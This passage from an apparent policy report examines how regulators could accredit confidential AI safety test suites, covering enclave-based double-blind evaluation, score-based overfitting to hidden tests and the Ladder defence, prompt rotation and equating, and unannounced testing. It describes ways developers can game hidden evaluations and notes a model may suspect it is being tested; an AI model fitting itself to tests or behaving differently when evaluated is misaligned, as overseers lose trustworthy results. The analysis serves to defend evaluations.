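When a company runs the model on its own servers, the testing body has to send its prompts there, so they are hard to hide from the company. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that a person who sits an exam remembers little of it, whereas an AI company can log every prompt. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that contracts and rules against logging have long kept outside prompts confidential. The testing body has to trust the company to follow them.

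*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a technical solution that Google and several partners tried in 2026. It uses a secure enclave, a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the operator can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it runs. Both sides check the fingerprint, send in the model and the prompts encrypted, and approve each other's code. The enclave then runs the test and releases the results. In the pilot, the nonprofit AVERI tested Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers, and AVERI couldn't see the model.

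Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot is evidence that such a test is possible, but not that it changes results. It also required more trust in Google than "double-blind" suggests. Breaking an enclave normally takes collusion between the cloud operator and the chip maker. Here Google owned the model, operated the cloud and helped to verify the software, and some of its code stayed closed to inspection, which AVERI accepted. The extra computing is under 5%. Legal agreements and code review take more effort, and the largest models would need many linked chips, whereas the pilot used one.

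### How can outsiders trust a secret test?

Secrecy can hide favouritism towards a client as well as faulty questions. Truong and colleagues discuss Scale AI, which ranks models on private questions and sells training data to developers. If its training data resembles its tests, its customers gain an advantage that outsiders can't measure. Supporters of full openness conclude that testers should publish everything and deal with contamination by continually adding new questions.

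Truong and colleagues would instead keep a test's content private and publish its design, meaning what it measures and the evidence that it does so. For example, the owner of the SAT, an American university admissions test, keeps current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Truong and colleagues would also hide the scoring thresholds, but this would not suit accreditation, because a company that loses a contract is entitled to know the pass mark and a buyer can't interpret a pass without it.

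Partial release answers some of the objection. MLCommons publishes a tenth of its practice prompts, so anyone can assess whether they sound like real requests. Checking whether the judge scored the hidden answers correctly still takes an independent inspector with access to them. A testing body could also publish each batch of prompts when it retires them, along with the judge's decisions. Outsiders would then find errors, though late. *Attestable Audits* (2025) helps with a narrower worry, that a tester never ran the test it reports. It uses enclaves to let outsiders verify that a stated benchmark ran, though a bad benchmark would pass this check too.

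None of this stops a model from suspecting that it is being tested, since it can do so without having seen the prompts before.

### How scores give away a hidden test

A developer can fit its product to a hidden test without reading a single item. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this for a contest in which entrants answer *n* yes-or-no questions and learn only their scores. An entrant submits *k* random answer sheets and keeps the ones that score above 50%. By luck, these agree with the hidden key slightly more often than not. The entrant then takes a majority vote among them on each question, which adds up the small agreements. The combined sheet scores well above 50% on the hidden test, although on any other questions it would be right only half the time. As in Gallego's result, the inflation grows roughly as

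√(k/n)

With 4,000 questions, the combined sheet would score about 54% after 100 submissions, 57% after 400 and 64% after 1,600.

An AI company submits an assistant rather than a list of answers, which makes the attack harder. But it could still submit variants that are extra cautious about different crimes and see which ones score higher. The danger is greatest when scores far outnumber items. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that the private ARC puzzle test was run about 10,000 times on the same 100 tasks. With that many scores per item, the formula no longer gives a useful limit on the inflation.

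The obvious safeguard is to limit how often each developer can take the test. Grother and colleagues explain that NIST accepts one face recognition submission from each developer every four months, partly to slow tuning to the test data. NIST kept the limit when it renamed the programme. However, a company that has fixed a dangerous flaw may have to wait months to prove it, and may have replaced the assistant by then.

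Blum and Hardt's own solution, the Ladder, limits what each attempt reveals. The host chooses a step size. A new result counts only if it beats the entrant's previous best by more than one step, in which case the host reports it rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the entrant sees the old best again. With a step of 0.5 percentage points, a developer trying to lower its failure rate might see this:

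| Submission | Failure rate on the hidden items | Rate the developer sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 2.0% |

The second and fourth submissions were improvements, but the developer can't tell. Small lucky gains disappear in the same way, so there is nothing to build on. A failure rate can drop by a whole step only so many times, which limits the total information that leaks however often the developer tries. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step size, the error in the best reported score is at most on the order of

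(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

On 4,000 items, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies √(k/n) by 10 but this bound by only about 1.1.

The Ladder method seems to lose little accuracy. Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the rankings were very close to Kaggle's. That contest had little overfitting, so the evidence for the method's benefit comes from their simulated attack. They also suggest that one reason heavily used tests often stay more reliable than theory predicts is that people who check only whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect already using the Ladder.

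Its protection weakens in two situations that matter for accreditation. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls, so an authority would have to count a company and its subsidiaries and partners as one applicant. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) points out that when a benchmark has several rankings, many more submissions can set a record and so reveal information about the test. Reporting a separate grade for each of AILuminate's 12 hazards similarly gives developers more information than the overall grade does.

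The Ladder's guarantee is also far too loose to support claims about rare failures, such as a 1% failure rate. With 1,200 prompts and three submissions, the proven limit on the error is about 26 percentage points at best.

A suite with a pass mark can use a simpler rule. The testing body tells a company only whether it passed, and stops testing when it does. Every earlier attempt gets the same answer, "fail", so the company can't learn which of its changes helped. The chance that an unsafe assistant passes is then at most the sum of its chances on each attempt. Suppose the pass mark is 4 unsafe answers, as in the validation file, and the judge misses 8% of failures. An assistant that fails on exactly 1 in 100 prompts has about a 1.5% chance of passing each time. Its chance of passing within three attempts is at most about 4.4%, and a fourth attempt would raise that maximum to nearly 6%. The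 file's limit of three scored runs therefore keeps the risk below 5%, as long as the company sees only the verdict.

### Replacing the prompts

Replacing the prompts makes most of what a company has learned about the old ones useless. Examiners usually build each version of a test from an item bank, a large store of questions written to the same description.

Even if the testing body draws prompts at random from the bank for each run, a company can train on some of them in advance. Suppose the bank holds 6,000 violent-crime prompts and a company has kept the 1,200 from its first run. On average, 240 of the prompts in its second run will be repeats. If it trains its assistant to refuse all the prompts it kept, a true failure rate of 1% will look like 0.8%, and the chance of passing will rise from about 1.5% to 6%. The testing body can avoid this by giving each company only prompts it hasn't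 had before, though the bank would then last each company only five runs.

A new version may turn out harder or easier than the old one. Examiners correct for this by equating, which means adjusting scores so they mean the same thing on both versions. They often do this by repeating some old questions, called anchors, in the new version. If this year's candidates do better than last year's on the anchors, they are probably more able, and examiners attribute the remaining difference in scores to the difficulty of the new questions. In the Rasch model described earlier, the anchors put every item's difficulty β on one scale, so the two versions give comparable estimates of ability θ.

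AI testers have an advantage over schools because they can run the same model on both versions of a test, but they lose much of that advantage when failures are rare. Suppose ten frozen assistants give 60 unsafe answers on the old version and 96 on the new one. The new version looks 1.6 times as hard, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.2, and the range is wider if the assistants fail on the same prompts. Weaker models would supply more failures, but they may fail on different prompts from good assistants.

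Equating also can't establish which version is right. If the new prompts are harder because users have found new ways to disguise requests, the pass mark should stay at 4 and more assistants should fail. If they are harder by accident, the mark should change. An authority can distinguish the two cases only by taking a fresh sample of real requests.

Anchors also help detect leaks. If new assistants refuse the anchors much more reliably than the new prompts, while the frozen assistants refuse both equally often, the anchors have probably leaked. MLCommons holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official AILuminate set to check for overfitting.

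### Tests that developers can't predict

Even new prompts may share a recognisable form. Evaluators can vary that form to check whether a model has learned it. *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots* starts from a well-known prompt that tempts a model into insider trading, generates 200 rewordings of different lengths, and runs each one 100 times per model. If a model refuses the original wording but not the others, that refusal is weak evidence of safety.

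The tested system may also differ from the one the company sells. MLCommons forbids companies to advertise an AILuminate result for a system whose weights, instructions or safety features differ from those it tested, and it can ban companies that break this rule. A testing body could check for such differences by sending some prompts without warning from ordinary customer accounts, where a special version made for the test would not help the company. But the company would receive these prompts in plain text. Testing in an enclave prevents that, but it covers only the model the company chose to supply. An authority that wants to guard against both problems needs both tests, with disposable prompts for the unannounced one.

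Uncertainty about what a test will cover can also help. Car makers strengthened the driver's side first because they knew which side would hit the barrier. Truong and colleagues cite an economic model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which an employer announces that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting a worker's results on two tasks, so the worker has to spread effort across both. This can work better than any fully transparent scheme if the worker dislikes risk and knows better than the employer which task is easier for them.

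Several measures can also limit one another. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue for such a set instead of one combined score. The 600 harmless prompts in the validation file already limit the failure score this way by exposing excessive refusals. Different testing methods can also complement one another. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a NIST pilot in which seven applications went through model testing, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make them fail) and field testing.

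Developers may eventually learn the whole set of measures, including everything the authority might pick at random. The set would then be one large test with the usual problems. It would still be harder to game than a single measure, as long as tricks that improve one score lower another while a safer assistant does better on all of them. This protection fails if the measures share a weakness. For example, if the same AI judge scores all of them, one way of fooling it may work on every measure. With more measures, more good assistants also fail by chance, as happens with the three tests in the Chinese standard.

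### Expiry dates and signs of decay

Gasser and colleagues want every major evaluation framework to carry a sunset clause, so that it lapses unless somebody shows that it still works. This shifts the burden of proof away from critics, who would otherwise have to show that a test has failed, often without access to the prompts or to real conversations.

Gasser and colleagues list four warning signs for an oversight body to watch: scores that suddenly reach the top of the scale, shrinking differences among the best systems, contamination, and test gains without matching gains in real-world outcomes. The first two are ambiguous, as saturation is on any safety test. A mismatch with real-world outcomes is much stronger evidence, but few organisations collect the data. The paper cites a March 2026 NIST study which found that monitoring after release lags well behind testing before it.

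They also hold that every metric becomes less informative when people try hard enough to score well on it. The evidence from other fields is more mixed, since crash ratings still predicted drivers' deaths after a whole industry had designed cars to score well on them. But nobody can know which tests will last, so an expiry date is sensible even if many suites don't need one.

Renewal has to be fast. If it took the 12 to 24 months that the FDA's programme for device tools usually needs, a suite with a one-year life would expire before its renewal. Gasser and colleagues describe an approach from the FDA's guidance on AI medical devices that could help. A company submits a plan stating which changes it will make to a device and how it will validate them. A suite's owner could likewise agree with the authority on how to add prompts or replace the judge, and make those changes without a new application.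 Extending the claim to fraud would still require a new application. Annual renewal could then concentrate on comparing the suite with recent real requests, since that evidence probably goes out of date fastest. The authority would also need the power to withdraw recognition early, like the power to revoke a verifier's licence.

### Do scores still predict harm?

The most convincing evidence for renewing a test's accreditation would be that assistants with better scores still do less harm. Nobody keeps usable records of crimes linked to chatbots, so an authority would have to measure the next best outcome, which is how often assistants give usable help with harmful requests in real conversations. Those conversations are hard to obtain. Ghosh and colleagues wrote AILuminate's prompts from scratch partly because they thought users' privacy made it almost impossible to use real ones. An enclave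 might help here too, by letting an outside judge run on real conversations and release only the counts.

Even with full access, reviewers would find it hard to detect a gradual decline in how well a suite predicts real use. Suppose they read 4,000 real requests for help with violent crime for each of 20 assistants, whose true failure rates average 1% with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Even if the suite tracked real use perfectly, chance errors in both measurements would limit the expected correlation between them to about 0.64. With only 20 assistants, the observed correlation could plausibly fall anywhere between 0.27 and 0.84, so a suite could lose much of its value before the decline was clear. But the same 80,000 requests would easily be enough to detect if assistants failed 40% more often in real use than on the suite, so the authority should check the average gap first.

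Catastrophes are too rare for this approach, as they are for judging a verifier's record. If ten certified models each ran for three years without causing one, the yearly risk per model could still be as high as 10% by the rule of three. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe. Authorities could instead count near misses, such as attacks that a company's monitors stopped at the last moment. These are more common, but counting them assumes that whatever reduces near misses also reduces catastrophes, and the fluoride trials showed that such assumptions can be wrong.

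### The case for accrediting no test

If tests need this much protection, authorities might do better not to recognise any. Gasser and colleagues lean towards this view. They want oversight rules to specify procedures before outcomes: who takes part in a decision, what would count as evidence of harm, and who has standing to object. They don't reject measurement, but an authority following their advice would examine how a company finds misuse and who can stop a release, instead of checking whether its system gave at most 4 unsafe answers. A related approach is to review a safety case, which is a written argument, with all its supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

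Case-by-case review avoids giving every developer the same target. It also lets a company use evidence that no common suite contains, such as its logs and users' complaints. A reviewer who finds a gap can ask for more evidence, which a company could skip if it only had to pass a fixed test.

But procedures can become targets too. The Taobao sellers of filing documents sold evidence of a process, and a company can hold review meetings that never change a decision. Safety cases depend heavily on the reviewer, who may be less expert than the company and sees the evidence the company selected. Two reviewers may also reach different conclusions about similar systems, which makes the systems hard for a buyer to compare. Most safety cases will cite test scores, so somebody still has to decide what those scores are worth, and without accreditation every reviewer has to do that again for every company.

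The objection to accreditation is strongest for catastrophic risk. An authority can't check whether scores predict catastrophes, so official recognition would suggest more confidence than the evidence supports. It would be more honest to rely on a reviewed argument that states its assumptions. The objection is weaker for failures that are frequent enough to count, such as a model giving usable help with violent crime. For these, an authority could accept a score on a recognised suite as one part of a safety case, without basing its decision on that score alone. Companies would then gain less from a passing score and have less reason to game the suite.

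### Protecting the violent-crime suite

The validation file already hides the prompts, limits companies to three scored runs and expires after 12 months. The table lists other safeguards an authority might add.

| Addition to the file | What it guards against | Cost or remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company that fails learns only that it failed. The numbers of workable plans and of refused harmless prompts appear only after a pass. | Learning from scores | Honest companies get less help, so they need practice prompts |
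| Every run uses 1,200 prompts new to that company. Subsidiaries and partners share its three runs. | Memorising prompts; extra attempts through other firms | A bank of at least 3,600 prompts; companies may still share them |
| Ten frozen assistants take each new version. | Unnoticed changes in difficulty | Too few failures for a precise correction |
| The testing body sends 300 prompts through customer accounts every quarter. | A special version for the test | Uses up prompts; would miss a mere doubling of the failure rate |
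| Renewal requires a new sample of 4,000 real requests, which a different judge scores. | Tuning to the suite's style or its judge | Needs access to private conversations |

A good assistant still has a reasonable chance of passing under these rules. If the judge misses 5% of failures, an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5% has about a 33% chance of passing each run and about a 70% chance of passing at least one of three. If the true failure rate is 0.3%, the chance of passing at least one of three is about 98%. In the example, the company's assistant had 6 marked answers. If the experts found no false alarms among them, the company would be told only that the assistant had failed. The company could then work with the practice prompts and try again on 1,200 new ones.
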